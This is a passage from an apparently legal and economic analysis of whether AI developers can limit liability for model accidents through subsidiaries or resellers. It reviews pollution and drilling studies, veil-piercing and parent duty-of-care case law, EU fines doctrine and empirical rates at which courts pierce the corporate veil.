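- Plants without a parent company showed no increase, although they were in the same regions and faced the same local economy.
- The increase came from subsidiaries with weaker credit scores, which were less likely to be able to pay for a cleanup themselves.
- Air and water pollution did not change detectably. The cleanup law mainly concerns the ground.
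- Production and employment did not change detectably either, so the plants seem to have polluted more for the same output.

The plants also took fewer precautions. They became 16–35% less likely, depending on the estimate, to report pollution-reducing changes to equipment or processes. Akey and Appel found no drop in changes to operating practices, such as better record keeping. That may be because new equipment usually costs more than a new procedure, so skipping it saves a company more.

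Subsidiaries' finances deteriorated as well. The share of plants with a high-risk credit score rose by about one percentage point from an average of 4.3%. Parents may have put less money into their subsidiaries because a subsidiary's insolvency had become less dangerous to them, or costs from the extra pollution may have weakened the subsidiaries. Akey and Appel could not show that more subsidiaries went out of business.

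The size of the pollution effect is less certain than its direction. Nearly 85% of the plants' reports on individual chemicals showed no ground pollution. Akey and Appel analysed the logarithm of one plus the number of pounds. With so many zeros, a percentage effect estimated this way can depend on the unit of measurement and on the number added. They report that adding 1,000 instead of 1 made no material difference. Among plants that had already polluted the ground in 1997, the increase was 7.5–9.6%.

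A more basic worry is that only eleven court regions differed in their rules, so another change in a few of them could distort the comparison. The result held when Akey and Appel dropped each region in turn and when they compared only neighbouring states with different rules. These checks, together with the evidence from plants that had no parent, make a regional coincidence unlikely. The plants report their own emissions, but they have little reason to lie because the inventory's penalties are for false reports, not high emissions.

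Making creditors bear more of a firm's cleanup costs can reduce pollution. *Environmental Liabilities, Creditors, and Corporate Pollution* (2022) examines the 2008 Apex Oil ruling, which stopped some companies from using bankruptcy to shed certain cleanup obligations and left their creditors with more of the cost. Lenders then charged these companies more, and pollution fell among firms near bankruptcy that released the chemicals in question. Pitchford, and later Che and Spier, had warned that liability for lenders could backfire by leaving the borrower with less to lose. In this case, the creditors' incentive to press for lower emissions seems to have mattered more.

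### Insurance and bonds for Texas drillers

An oil well abandoned without being plugged can contaminate groundwater, and a small driller that goes bankrupt leaves others to pay for the damage. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened in Texas after a 2001 law required drillers to buy private cover for damage beyond their own assets. Insurers based premiums on a driller's ability to pay environmental costs and its safety record, according to the American Economic Association's account of the research. If small firms had been relying on bankruptcy to avoid these costs, the rule should have affected them most.

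Boomhower found that small firms' environmental outcomes improved substantially and their oil and gas production fell. Most of the lost production moved to larger firms with better environmental records. Some high-cost production disappeared, but its harm to society may have exceeded its benefits. This bears on Shavell's worry that such requirements might shut out worthwhile firms.

Large firms are an imperfect comparison for small ones, because they took over part of the small firms' business. If small firms' output falls while large firms' output rises, the gap between them exaggerates the effect on total production. Some of the improvement among small firms could also come from the worst operators leaving rather than from the remaining ones taking more care. The public benefits either way, but the departures alone would not show that insurance makes a given company more careful.

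The amounts that firms must guarantee can be very small. McFarland, in *RRC Sunset Review Part III*, describes a Texas rule that requires an operator with one to ten wells to provide a $25,000 bond, a guarantee that pays if the operator fails to plug them. That is $2,500 a well for an operator with ten. *Managing Environmental Liability* compared required bonds with what 13 state agencies had spent plugging abandoned wells and found that in 11 of the states the bonds did not cover the average cost. A company that has posted a bond of this size can still leave most of the bill to the state, even if the vetting that comes with the bond keeps out some of the worst operators.

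Insurance has a mixed record in other industries too. Trout collects cases in which insurers enforced safety codes, audited their customers and paid for safety research. In other cases, insurers underpriced risks to win market share or encouraged customers to treat safety checks as a formality and hide information.

### How the models compare with the evidence

The evidence supports the central prediction of Shavell's model, that companies take less care when they stand to pay for less of the harm. Akey and Appel found the effects among the subsidiaries least able to pay, as the model predicts. Production stayed the same while precautions fell, so this looks more like the lack of care Shavell described than an expansion of dangerous business.

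The measured effect is far smaller than in the earlier example, where moving the liability to Seller made an accident ten times as likely. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Seller could pay only 2.5% of the harm, whereas many of the subsidiaries in the pollution data could pay for a cleanup, so their parents' protection made no difference. The 1998 decision also only strengthened protection that parents already had. Courts could still pierce the veil or hold a parent liable for running a site itself, and a separate law continued to regulate waste at working plants. That regulation did not prevent the increase, which suggests that safety rules don't fully replace liability.

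LoPucki's prediction that companies would escape liability by moving assets and activities around has weaker support. Ringleb and Wiggins support it, but the oil companies, and the firms that Gormley and Matsa studied, often did the opposite. The evidence on risk-taking by companies near bankruptcy is also mixed. Akey and Appel found the largest increases in pollution among parent companies in poor financial health, but they cite several studies of other kinds of risk in which troubled companies did not gamble.

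### What carries over to AI developers

Pollution is convenient to study because thousands of plants report it every year, and a change of a few percent shows up in the total. Nobody could measure the effect of limited liability on severe AI accidents this way. Suppose ten developers each release one model, and each model has a 5% chance of causing a €2 billion accident because its developer has spent nothing on care. There is a 60% chance that no accident happens. If all ten developers had taken full care and reduced the risk to 0.5% per model, that chance would be 95%. Observers who saw no accidents would therefore learn very little about whether the developers had taken care.

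Researchers would have to measure precautions instead, as Akey and Appel did with equipment changes. They could compare how long developers test a model before release, how many people work on its security and how quickly they fix known faults. Even then, there are too few frontier developers for the kind of comparison that was possible with 6,953 parent companies. The pollution studies give a reason to expect protected owners to take less care, but they don't provide a percentage that anyone should apply to AI.

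Like frontier developers, Brooks's oil companies were large and well known, and they had a lot to lose if a careless contractor caused a disaster. A developer also has reason not to hand its model weights, which are among its most valuable assets, to a small company that might fail to protect them. This makes a sale to an independent firm like Reseller less attractive than putting the model in a subsidiary.

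But an oil company that hires an independent carrier gives up control of the ship. In restructuring B, Parent still runs the model, so it doesn't have to rely on Reseller to be careful. The loss of control that discouraged the oil companies from outsourcing is therefore much smaller for an AI developer, which makes Brooks's result less reassuring than it first appears.

Reputation may also help less than one might hope. In Akey and Appel's data, subsidiaries of publicly traded companies increased their pollution most, although more investors and journalists watch such companies. The effect was concentrated among companies whose executives' pay rose with the volatility of the share price, as it does with stock options. AI developers that pay their executives this way could have a similar problem. But ground pollution can go unnoticed for years, whereas customers would quickly hear about an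 AI accident that shut down a hospital, if someone could trace it to the model.

The Texas evidence applies most directly to companies like Reseller, which, like small drillers, have few assets. A bond or insurance requirement could keep some of them from taking on a role they can't afford. Insurers could judge a driller partly by its past accidents and violations, but no developer has a history of €2 billion accidents, so an insurer would have to inspect the developer's testing and security directly. If Reseller had bought the policy, the insurer would need Parent's cooperation to do this.

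## Court decisions on reaching the parent company

If Seller causes a €2 billion accident and can pay only €50 million, its victims will try to collect the rest from Parent. Courts have made parent companies pay on three grounds. They can pierce the corporate veil and hold Parent liable for what Seller owes. They can find Parent itself at fault, which doesn't require piercing the veil. And in some areas of EU law, mainly competition law, they treat a parent and its subsidiary as a single undertaking.

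Piercing the veil can make Parent liable for Seller's whole debt, which might include a fine as well as damages. A claim based on Parent's own fault covers only the harm that fault caused, but it can succeed even if Seller has plenty of money and the two companies have carefully kept their affairs separate.

### Piercing the veil in the United States

The rules differ from state to state, but most have two parts. The claimant must show that the owner dominated the company so completely that it had no real independence, and used that control to do something wrongful or unfair. With a thinly capitalised company, the argument is usually about whether running a risky business on so little money is unfair enough to meet the second part.

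In the early 1960s, a New York taxi ran down John Walkovszky. The cab belonged to one of ten companies in which William Carlton was said to hold shares. Each company had two cabs, and each cab apparently carried only the $10,000 of insurance that the state required. In *Walkovszky v Carlton* (1966), a majority of the New York Court of Appeals dismissed the claim against Carlton but let Walkovszky file a new one. The majority reasoned that a company's few assets and minimum insurance could not be enough by themselves to make a shareholder personally liable, because thousands of drivers who owned a single cab through a company would then be liable too. It said the legislature should raise the required insurance if it was too low. It also accepted that people may set up a company specifically to avoid personal liability.

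Judge Keating dissented, writing that the owners had deliberately given the companies too little capital and had drained off their income ever since. Keating thought the legislature had set the $10,000 insurance minimum for people who couldn't afford more, not to protect businesses that could.

*Walkovszky* offers Parent less protection than it offered Carlton. The majority distinguished between a shareholder who carries on the business personally and a company that is only a fragment of a larger corporate enterprise. If the company is such a fragment, the larger enterprise is liable, but its individual shareholders are not. Carlton was an individual, whereas Parent is a company that trains the model and runs it for Seller's customers. A New York court could therefore treat Seller as a fragment of Parent's business without making any of Parent's own shareholders liable. Walkovszky later rewrote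 the complaint against Carlton, and in 1968 a majority of the appeal judges let the new version stand, as Cetient's *Walkovszky v. Carlton* records.

The California Supreme Court gave more weight to a company's lack of capital in *Minton v. Cavaney* (1961), a case about a girl who drowned in a public swimming pool. The company that ran the pool rented it and never had substantial assets. Cavaney, the company's lawyer, was also a director and its secretary and treasurer, and was due to receive a third of the shares. The court held that owners are personally liable if they provide too little capital and actively take part in running the company. It still overturned the $10,000 judgment against Cavaney's estate, because Cavaney never had a chance to dispute the company's negligence or the amount of the damages.

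Parent's active part in Seller's business seems to help victims who rely on *Minton*. But later California courts have generally treated thin capital as one factor among several, and the pool company in *Minton* had almost no capital, while Seller has €50 million.

Insurance can also count as capital. In 1984, a truck belonging to the company Contrux hit Konrad Radaszewski, a motorcyclist. Contrux's owner, Telecom, had started it with $25,000, according to the dissenting judge, and financed it mostly through loans. A mortgage on all of Contrux's assets later secured those loans, so other creditors could expect little or nothing. But Contrux had $11 million of liability insurance, more than federal rules required.

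In *Radaszewski v. Telecom Corporation* (1992), the Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, applied Missouri law, which treats undercapitalisation as evidence that the owner acted improperly. The majority accepted that Telecom's subsidiary, Contrux, was undercapitalised in the accounting sense. It held that this didn't matter because courts examine capital to see whether a company can pay, and insurance can show that just as well. The insurer behind $10 million of the cover became insolvent two years after the accident. The majority called buying that policy a possible error of business judgment, not evidence of a bad motive, and dismissed the claim against Telecom. The dissenting judge thought a cheap policy from a weak insurer might have been an easy way to satisfy the regulator, and wanted a trial.

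A recent New York case involved a parent company that had taken money out of its subsidiary. Bronwen Bastone, former head of human resources at the financial firm Exos Securities, won an arbitration award of about $2.9 million against the firm. Within five months of the start of arbitration, the group had moved all but four of the firm's 92 employees to the parent's payroll. The firm also sent the parent nearly $2 million and had less than $250,000 left when the award fell due. The group said it had already planned the reorganisation and that the payments covered shared expenses.

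In *Bastone v Exos Fin. LLC* (2025), a judge of the New York Supreme Court, which is a trial court, let Bastone collect the whole award from the parent. The judge listed factors that suggest domination, including inadequate capital, mixed funds, shared officers and offices, and neglect of corporate formalities. The claimant must also show unfairness, but doesn't have to prove fraud. Here the unfairness was that the parent carried on the business while Bastone could collect almost nothing. The judge added that the standard in Delaware, where many American companies are incorporated, is not materially different. Lawyers, however, often regard Delaware courts as more reluctant to pierce the corporate veil.

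*Bastone* is an unpublished trial decision about an employee's pay, so it is weak authority for a case about an AI accident. But a higher court had taken a similar view of a property company, according to *The allegations were sufficient to support piercing the corporate veil* (Freeman, 2023). The buyers of a house alleged that the company's owner had paid out the proceeds of the sale without leaving the company enough to meet its obligations. The appeal judges held that these allegations were enough for the case to go ahead.

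### What this means for Parent and Seller

Parent could prepare for most of these arguments by giving Seller its own directors, office, bank account and budget, and buying it some insurance. None of this would reduce Parent's control over the model, which comes from holding the weights. The judges in these cases, however, asked who controlled the company.

Seller's €50 million is also far more than most companies in veil-piercing cases have had. A judge would have to decide how much capital is adequate for a business whose worst possible accident has never happened. If Parent could show that Seller's capital covered the losses the industry expected when Seller started, a court might well find that capital adequate.

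Parent's riskiest move would be to take all of Seller's money after the accident. In *Bastone*, the parent had to pay the full award even though it had received less than that amount. By taking back Seller's €50 million, Parent could expose itself to a claim for €2 billion. Taking out profits every year while Seller was solvent would be safer, though New York courts may also object if an owner leaves nothing for claims it can foresee.

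*Radaszewski* suggests that a low insurance requirement could backfire. If a law required companies like Seller to carry €100 million of insurance and Seller bought it, Parent could argue that the legislature considered Seller financially responsible. The victims of a €2 billion accident would gain €100 million but might lose their best argument for piercing the veil.

### Piercing the veil in England

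English judges have been much less willing to accept such arguments. In *Adams v Cape Industries* (1990), workers from an asbestos factory in Texas had won a default judgment in the United States against Cape, an English company whose group mined and sold asbestos. An English court would enforce the judgment only if Cape itself had been present in the United States, but Cape had sold its asbestos there through other companies.

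The Court of Appeal refused to treat the group as a single economic unit. It would disregard a company only if that company was a façade concealing the true facts. The judges recognised that Cape had arranged its business so that liability for future claims would fall on other companies in the group. They said the right to do this was "inherent in our corporate law", whether or not it was desirable.

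The UK Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine further in *Prest v Petrodel* (2013), a divorce case in which the husband's companies held several houses. Lord Sumption wrote that a court may pierce the veil only when someone already under a legal obligation deliberately evades it, or frustrates its enforcement, by putting a company they control in the way. Some other judges doubted that every case would fit this rule. The husband had not used his companies in this way, so the court did not pierce the veil. The wife got the houses anyway, because the companies held them on trust for the husband.

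If Parent sets up Seller before launching the model, nobody yet has a claim for Parent to evade. An English court would therefore be very unlikely to pierce the veil, even if Seller had €50 instead of €50 million. It might do so if a judge ordered Parent to withdraw a model and Parent then relaunched it through Seller.

| Law applied | Weight of thin capital |
|---|---|
| New York (*Walkovszky*) | Not enough by itself if the company has the required insurance |
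| California (*Minton*) | Can be enough if the owner also takes an active part in the business |
| Missouri (*Radaszewski*) | Evidence of an improper purpose, which adequate insurance can rebut |
| New York (*Bastone*) | One sign of domination; draining the company can supply the unfairness |
| England (*Adams*, *Prest*) | Almost none |

How often claimants succeed with such arguments is a separate question, which researchers have tried to answer by counting decisions.

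### A parent that runs the facility

Claimants don't need to pierce the corporate veil if the parent itself caused the harm. The leading U.S. case is *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998), the Supreme Court decision that Akey and Appel used to study pollution. FindLaw reproduces the opinion.

A chemical plant near Muskegon, Michigan, badly polluted the soil and groundwater. From 1965 to 1972, the plant belonged to a subsidiary of CPC International, which later changed its name to Bestfoods. The subsidiary no longer existed when the government sued to recover cleanup costs. But the cleanup law makes anyone who operated a polluting facility liable, and the government argued that CPC had operated the plant.

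The trial judge agreed, largely because CPC owned the whole subsidiary and had put its own executives in charge of it. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this reasoning, holding that a court must ask whether the parent ran the plant, not whether it ran the subsidiary. People often hold positions in both companies, and courts presume that they act for the subsidiary when they do the subsidiary's work. A parent may also monitor its subsidiary's performance, supervise its budget and set general policies without becoming the plant's operator.

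The court then described ways a parent could be an operator. The parent could run the plant, alone or with the subsidiary. Someone with positions in both companies could depart so far from normal practice that they were really serving the parent. Or someone who worked only for the parent could direct what happened at the plant. Some evidence of this third kind existed against CPC. Its director of environmental affairs, G.R.D. Williams, had no position in the subsidiary but had issued directives on how it should answer regulators. The Supreme Court sent the case back for the lower courts to examine Williams's role, without deciding whether CPC was liable.

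In a footnote, the court quoted a scholar's example of a parent that had respected every corporate formality and given its subsidiary adequate capital, but supervised the subsidiary's disposal of hazardous waste every day. The scholar thought such a parent should be liable even though nobody could pierce the corporate veil. Parent could be in the same position even after following all its lawyers' advice about Seller.

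In restructuring A, Parent is more involved than CPC was. CPC's subsidiary owned the plant and employed its managers, while Parent keeps the model on its own servers, and its own engineers decide how to train and update it. Many of them have no job at Seller, just as Williams had none at CPC's subsidiary. Parent could give its engineers second jobs at Seller, so that courts would presume they were acting for Seller. But that presumption weakens when an act hurts the subsidiary and helps the parent, such as skipping safety tests to save Parent money and leaving Seller to face the lawsuits.

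In *Bestfoods*, the court interpreted one environmental law, and the AI laws now in force don't make a model's operator pay for harm in this way. But the court relied on the general principle that a company is responsible for what its own people do, and that principle isn't limited to pollution.

### A parent that takes charge of safety

English courts have reached a similar result through negligence law. David Chandler loaded bricks for a Cape subsidiary between 1959 and 1962, next to an open-sided factory that made asbestos. Fifty years later he had asbestosis, but the subsidiary had been dissolved and its insurance didn't cover the disease.

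In *Chandler v Cape plc* (2012), the Court of Appeal held that Cape, which had won in *Adams*, had itself owed a duty of care to Chandler, an employee of its subsidiary. Cape had a doctor researching the link between asbestos and lung disease, knew about the escaping dust and gave the subsidiary instructions on other matters. It should have advised the subsidiary on how to protect its workers or made sure that the subsidiary protected them. Lady Justice Arden "emphatically" rejected any suggestion that the court was piercing the veil, in a passage quoted in Corporate Law and Governance's *parent company owed duty of care to subsidiary company employee* (2012). The subsidiary's later dissolution was irrelevant, because the duty depended on what Cape knew and did at the time.

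Arden summarised four circumstances in which a parent may owe such a duty, although the list is not exhaustive. Parent would meet most of them under restructuring A:

| Circumstance in *Chandler* | Parent and Seller |
|---|---|
| The two businesses are the same in a relevant respect | Both supply the same model |
| The parent has, or should have, superior knowledge of safety | Parent trained the model and can examine it in ways that Seller can't |
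| The parent knew, or should have known, that the subsidiary's system was unsafe | Depends on the accident, but Parent's tests and usage records might show it |
| The parent should have foreseen that the subsidiary or its employees would rely on its knowledge | Seller can't evaluate the model properly without Parent's help |

The court also held that a parent doesn't need to have interfered in its subsidiary's safety policies. It may be enough that the parent regularly intervened in other matters, such as production and funding.

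Chandler was an employee, whereas most victims of an AI accident would have no connection with either company. The claimants in the UK Supreme Court's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* (2019) were about 1,826 people in poor farming communities in Zambia. They alleged that a copper mine had poisoned the water they used for drinking and irrigation, and they sued both the local company that ran the mine and Vedanta, its ultimate parent in Britain. The question at this stage was whether English courts could hear the case, so the judges held only that the claim against Vedanta was arguable.

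Lord Briggs wrote that the liability of parent companies isn't a special category of negligence. Owning a subsidiary lets a parent intervene in its operations but doesn't oblige it to. In the passage quoted by UKSC Blog's *Case Comment*, liability depends on how far the parent actually took over, controlled, supervised or advised on the management of those operations.

Two years later, the UK Supreme Court applied the same reasoning to Shell. In *Okpabi and others (Appellants) v Royal Dutch Shell Plc and another (Respondents)*, some 42,500 Nigerians said that oil had leaked from pipelines run by a Shell subsidiary. The judges again found an arguable case against the parent, relying in part on two internal documents about how the group made decisions (Publicnow, 2021). A parent can take over or share the management of a particular activity without controlling everything its subsidiary does,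 a point Boies Schiller Flexner also discuss.

Quadrant Chambers list four ways in which the Shell claimants said that a parent could come to owe a duty:

- It takes over the management of the activity, or shares it.
- It gives the subsidiary defective safety advice or policies, which the subsidiary follows as a matter of course.
- It issues safety policies for the group and takes active steps to make sure that subsidiaries apply them.
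- It leads others to believe that it supervises and controls the subsidiary to a particular degree.

The court treated these as convenient headings, not as separate tests. The last could matter a great deal to AI developers because, as Kingsley Napley (2021) explain, a parent that publicly claims control may arguably owe a duty even if it doesn't exercise that control. California's law requires Parent to publish a risk framework. If the framework describes how Parent tests its models, watches for misuse and decides when to withdraw them, victims could use it to argue that Parent had taken responsibility for safety.

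### Why a developer is exposed through its own conduct

The parent of a mining group can appoint competent local managers, leave safety to them and check only the accounts. Critics have complained that *Chandler* and *Vedanta* therefore give parents a reason to do less about safety, since a parent that never gets involved may owe no duty to anyone. The complaint is fair, but it applies less to AI developers, because Parent can't train and run a model while staying out of its operation.

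Parent chooses the training data, decides how much testing is enough, and runs the servers that produce every answer Seller's customers receive. If its monitoring shows that people are using the model to attack hospitals, Parent is the company that could stop them. Under *Vedanta*, the power to withdraw a model would not by itself create a duty to withdraw it. But Parent is also running the model, and continuing to run it after learning of the danger would be Parent's choice.

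Parent can easily protect itself from veil piercing by keeping good paperwork. To escape a claim about its own conduct, it would have to move its researchers, servers and release decisions into Seller and then let Seller run them without interference. Few developers would want to give a subsidiary that much freedom with their main product. If Parent did so, Seller would at least be able to do the safety work, although it still couldn't pay for a large accident.

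Parent's own conduct makes Parent easier to sue, but victims would still have to prove that it was careless and that more care would have prevented the harm. If a criminal used the model, Parent would argue that the criminal caused the damage. Courts in many countries also restrict negligence claims for purely financial losses, which could make up much of the cost of a cyberattack. Among the English claimants, Chandler won at trial, but the Supreme Court found only an arguable case against Vedanta and Shell. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Vedanta Resources PLC and another (Appellants) v Lungowe and others (Respondents)* notes that Vedanta and the mining company later settled with more than 2,500 villagers, so no judge decided whether Vedanta had been negligent.

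### A corporate group as one undertaking

EU competition law comes closest to ignoring the corporate veil. The EU treaties' ban on cartels applies to undertakings, not to individual companies. *Akzo Nobel v Commission* (2009) arose after the European Commission fined the parent company of a Dutch chemicals group and several of its subsidiaries over a cartel in an animal feed additive. The parent objected that it had not taken part.

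The Court of Justice held that this was no defence. If a parent can exercise decisive influence over a subsidiary and does so, the two are one undertaking and are jointly and severally liable for the fine, so the Commission can make the parent pay. Where the parent owns all the shares, the court presumes that it exercises this influence. The parent can try to prove that the subsidiary acts independently on the market, but parents rarely succeed.

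In *Sumal* (2021), the court applied the idea to a claim for damages against a subsidiary for its parent's infringement. The Commission had fined Daimler for its part in a cartel of truck makers. A Spanish company that had acquired two trucks sued Daimler's Spanish subsidiary, which the Commission had not fined. The court held that a victim may bring such a claim if the parent and subsidiary belong to the same undertaking and the subsidiary's business has a specific link to the infringement. To meet the second condition, Daimler's subsidiary would need to have sold the same kind of product that the cartel covered.

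If the AI Act worked like this, restructuring A would achieve very little. Parent owns all of Seller, so the Commission could presume that Parent exercised decisive influence over Seller and fine both companies. Sharing a model would probably also be a close enough link to meet the test in *Sumal*.

### Fines on data protection and AI

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, is a better guide to the AI Act than competition law. It places duties on a controller, the person who decides why and how to process personal data. As with "provider", one company in a group can hold this role without the others. However, the ceiling on GDPR fines depends on the turnover of an "undertaking", which, according to a recital, has the same meaning as in competition law.

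The Court of Justice has treated the maximum fine and a company's role as controller as separate matters. In *Deutsche Wohnen* (2023), the Berlin data protection authority had fined a property company about €14.5 million for keeping tenants' data longer than necessary. The court held that the concept of an undertaking is relevant to calculating the fine, but not to whether an authority may fine a particular controller. The authority must also show that the controller broke the law intentionally or negligently.

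*ILVA* (2025) concerned a Danish furniture chain that had failed to delete the data of at least 350,000 former customers. Prosecutors charged only the chain, not its owner, but asked for a fine of 1.5 million kroner, based partly on the turnover of the group that owned it. A local court imposed 100,000 kroner, based only on the chain's own turnover. When an appeal court asked for guidance, the Court of Justice replied that the maximum fine depends on the turnover of the whole undertaking. It added that judges may also consider the group's economic strength when they set the actual fine, so that it deters.

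The Commission can use *ILVA* to argue that Parent's turnover should count under the AI Act. Both the GDPR and the AI Act require fines to be dissuasive, and a ceiling based on Seller's turnover would let a large group choose its own maximum. Parent would reply that Article 101, which covers fines for general-purpose models, refers only to the provider's turnover, while Article 99, which covers fines for AI systems, mentions undertakings. The Act also appears to have no recital like the one in the GDPR. Judges usually insist that a law state penalties clearly, so they may hesitate to raise a ceiling from €15 million to €600 million by reading "undertaking" into an article that omits it.

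The Commission therefore has a good argument for using group turnover in cases about AI systems. The answer is less clear for models, but a court might allow group turnover there too, to avoid the odd result that a group faces a larger maximum fine for a faulty recruitment tool than for a dangerous frontier model.

It would be much harder to make Parent pay a fine imposed on Seller. Under *Akzo Nobel*, a parent can be liable because the undertaking itself broke the competition rules. Under the AI Act, the provider breaks the rules, and the Act defines a provider as a person or body, not as an economic unit. So even if the Commission won the argument about turnover, it could not collect anything from Parent unless it showed that Parent was itself a provider.

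A large fine on Seller could still put pressure on Parent. Seller would become insolvent unless Parent paid, and the group might lose its European business. Parent would compare the fine with the cost of starting again through another subsidiary. It would be more likely to pay if it expected the Commission to keep the model off the market.

### Parent and Reseller

Piercing Reseller's veil could let a court reach its shareholders, but Parent isn't one of them because Reseller has different owners. The judges in *Walkovszky* discussed an older case, *Mangan*, in which a company had to pay for an accident although it held no shares in the firm that owned the taxi. The company's name was on the cabs, and it serviced, repaired and dispatched them. Parent does something similar when it maintains the model and answers every request from Reseller's customers. But the same people owned most of both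 companies in *Mangan*, and in restructuring B the brand is Reseller's, so a claim on this basis would probably fail.

The undertaking doctrine doesn't help much either, because an independent company normally forms its own undertaking. Competition law makes an exception for genuine agents, which bear almost none of the financial risk of the contracts they make for someone else. If Reseller only collected a commission while Parent set the prices and carried the losses, the Commission could argue that the exception applied. A reseller that sets its own prices and keeps its own profits is not a genuine agent.

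A claim based on Parent's own conduct hardly depends on ownership. In *Bestfoods*, the court wrote that anyone who operates a polluting facility is liable, whether they are the owner's parent, its business partner or "even a saboteur". The English cases take a similar approach. In *Vedanta v Lungowe*, Lord Briggs applied the ordinary principles of negligence that also govern third parties, as Mondaq's *Supreme Court Confirms Zambia Environmental Group Claims Can Proceed Against Parent Company* explains. Lawyers quickly saw what this might mean for independent suppliers, and Opinio Juris' *Implication of UK Supreme Court decision in Vedanta v. Lungowe* (2019) discussed supply chains within two weeks of the judgment.

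In restructuring B, Parent runs the model for Reseller's customers just as it does for Seller's, so its exposure to liability is much the same. Reseller's promise to reimburse Parent does not stop the victims from suing Parent directly, because they never agreed to it. The same is true of C while Parent operates the model under a licence. In D, Parent is just as exposed if the model runs on Parent's servers, regardless of what the licence forbids.

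A developer's position changes most if it sells the model's weights outright and the buyer moves them to its own servers. The developer can no longer monitor, correct or switch off the model, and a court would have little reason to hold the developer responsible for how the buyer runs it. Victims could still sue over the developer's carelessness before the sale, such as skipping obvious tests or finding a serious danger and not telling the buyer.

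## How often courts pierce the veil

American courts pierced the veil in between a fifth and a half of the decisions researchers have studied, depending on which decisions they included. Thompson (1991), whose *Piercing the Corporate Veil* set the pattern for later studies, searched the legal database Westlaw for decisions up to 1985 and found 1,583 on veil piercing. Courts had pierced the veil in 636 of them, or 40%. They never did so against the shareholders of a publicly traded company, though only nine claimants had tried.

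Oh (2010) repeated the study with broader search terms and another 21 years of decisions. The search found 15,188 cases. Oh kept 2,908, and courts pierced the veil in 49% of them. Matheson (2009), in *The Modern Law of Corporate Groups*, looked only at attempts to reach a parent company. Courts allowed 74 of 360, or 21%. McPherson and Raja (2010) sampled 236 decisions and found an even lower success rate against parent companies.

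| Study | Decisions | Years | All owners | Individual owners | Corporate owners | Contract claims | Tort claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thompson | 1,583 | To 1985 | 40% | 43% | 37% | 42% | 31% |
| Oh | 2,908 | To 2006 | 49% | 52% | 41% | 46% | 48% |
| Matheson | 360 | 1990–2008 | – | – | 21% | – | – |
| McPherson and Raja | 236 | 1996–2005 | – | – | 16% | 31% | 15% |

Thompson and Oh both found that courts pierce the veil less often to reach corporate owners than individual ones. Many scholars had expected the opposite, because nobody loses a home when a parent company pays. In Thompson's data, very small companies account for the difference. Courts pierced the veil in half of the cases about companies with a single individual shareholder, but in only 35% of those about private companies with more than three. The rate for corporate owners was 37%.

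### Tort victims and contract creditors

Thompson also found that courts pierced the veil less often for tort claims, which arise from accidents and other wrongs, than for contract claims, and the gap was too large to put down to chance. Scholars had expected the opposite, because people with contract claims had chosen to deal with the company.

Misrepresentation explains part of the gap between contract and tort claims. Courts pierced the veil in 94% of the cases where they found it, and most of those were contract cases. But contract claims still succeeded more often than tort claims when Thompson excluded these cases. The mix of defendants may also matter, since about two-thirds of the tort cases were against owners that were themselves corporations, and courts held those owners liable less often than individuals.

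In Oh's data, tort claims succeeded slightly more often than contract claims, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Thompson's and Oh's findings differ most for the years they both studied. For decisions up to 1985, Thompson found that tort claimants won 31% of the time, while Oh found that they won 53% of the time.

The two searches found different cases, and the researchers discarded different ones, which is a more likely cause of the disagreement than how they classified fraud. For example, Oh has 52 decisions under Ohio law from those years, and Thompson has 14. Oh treated fraud as a separate kind of claim, whereas Thompson distributed fraud cases among the other categories. That can't explain the disagreement, because when Oh distributed them too, the tort claimants' lead grew.

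Oh's result also reverses after 1985, when tort claims succeeded 43% of the time and contract claims 47%. Hodge and Sachs, who sampled decisions from 1986 to 1995, found that tort claims succeeded more often, by 36% to 31%, while McPherson and Raja found that they succeeded far less often in the following decade. Relying on either ordering would be unwise.

The dispute matters less when the owner is a corporation, as Parent is. Oh's study also compared claimants who had chosen to deal with the company with those who had not. Against individual owners, involuntary claimants won 57% of the time and voluntary claimants 50%. Against corporate owners, both groups won 41% of the time.

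Studies of other countries' decisions have produced the same disagreement. Mitchell counted 290 British decisions from 1888 to 1998, and Ramsay and Noakes counted 104 Australian ones up to 1999. Both studies followed Thompson's method and found that contract claims succeeded more often than tort claims. Oh then recounted British decisions up to 2006 with the newer method, which left 188 decisions, and found that tort claims succeeded more often. Since the result changed with the method in Britain as well, the method probably accounts for much of the American disagreement. These British decisions came before the UK Supreme Court narrowed the doctrine in *Prest*, so they are a poor guide to what an English court would do now.

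### What counts as a case

Thompson's 1,583 decisions include 164 in which a company asked the court to ignore its own separate existence, usually to get some benefit. Courts agreed in 13% of these, and leaving them out raises Thompson's overall rate from 40% to 43%. Thompson also included 141 decisions about whether a court had jurisdiction, for example over a parent company in another state, rather than whether the parent must pay.

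Oh left out jurisdiction cases and many cases under tax, labour, bankruptcy and environmental statutes that apply their own tests. Oh also excluded cases that ended without a trial, such as those dismissed at the start. Excluding them can raise the success rate considerably, because counting early rulings adds many defeats for claimants and few victories. An owner who wins an early motion usually ends the claim against it, which a researcher can record as a refusal to pierce, whereas the case continues if the owner loses. Oh's rule would exclude *Walkovszky*, the New York taxi case, because the court ruled on whether the complaint was good enough to proceed.

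Matheson thought that courts pierced the veil about half as often for parents as in general. Oh objected that this compared cases from after 1990 with much older ones. But the passage of time explains little of the gap, because Oh's own rate for corporate parents was 43% before 1990 and 39% from 1990 to 2006. Oh suggests that differences in how the two researchers collected their cases may account for the rest. An estimate of how often courts would pierce the veil for a company like Parent is therefore 21% using Matheson's data or 39% using Oh's, although the two cover nearly the same years.

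### Which disputes reach a judge

Even a complete collection of court opinions would leave out most disputes. Trubek and colleagues surveyed 5,000 American households and found that about 5% of grievances involving more than $1,000 led to a court filing. Many filed claims then settle.

*Disputing Limited Liability* (Boyd and Hoffman, 2010) followed a sample of veil-piercing claims through the federal trial courts over five years, starting from complaints instead of published opinions to get closer to the full set of disputes. About two-thirds of the cases settled. The results otherwise largely agreed with Thompson's, including that courts pierced the veil more often for people who had chosen to deal with the company. Boyd and Hoffman write that a defendant can do "very little, apart from being very big" to protect itself. Parent is very big, but Seller's victims would have far more at stake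 than most claimants in these cases and could probably afford equally good lawyers.

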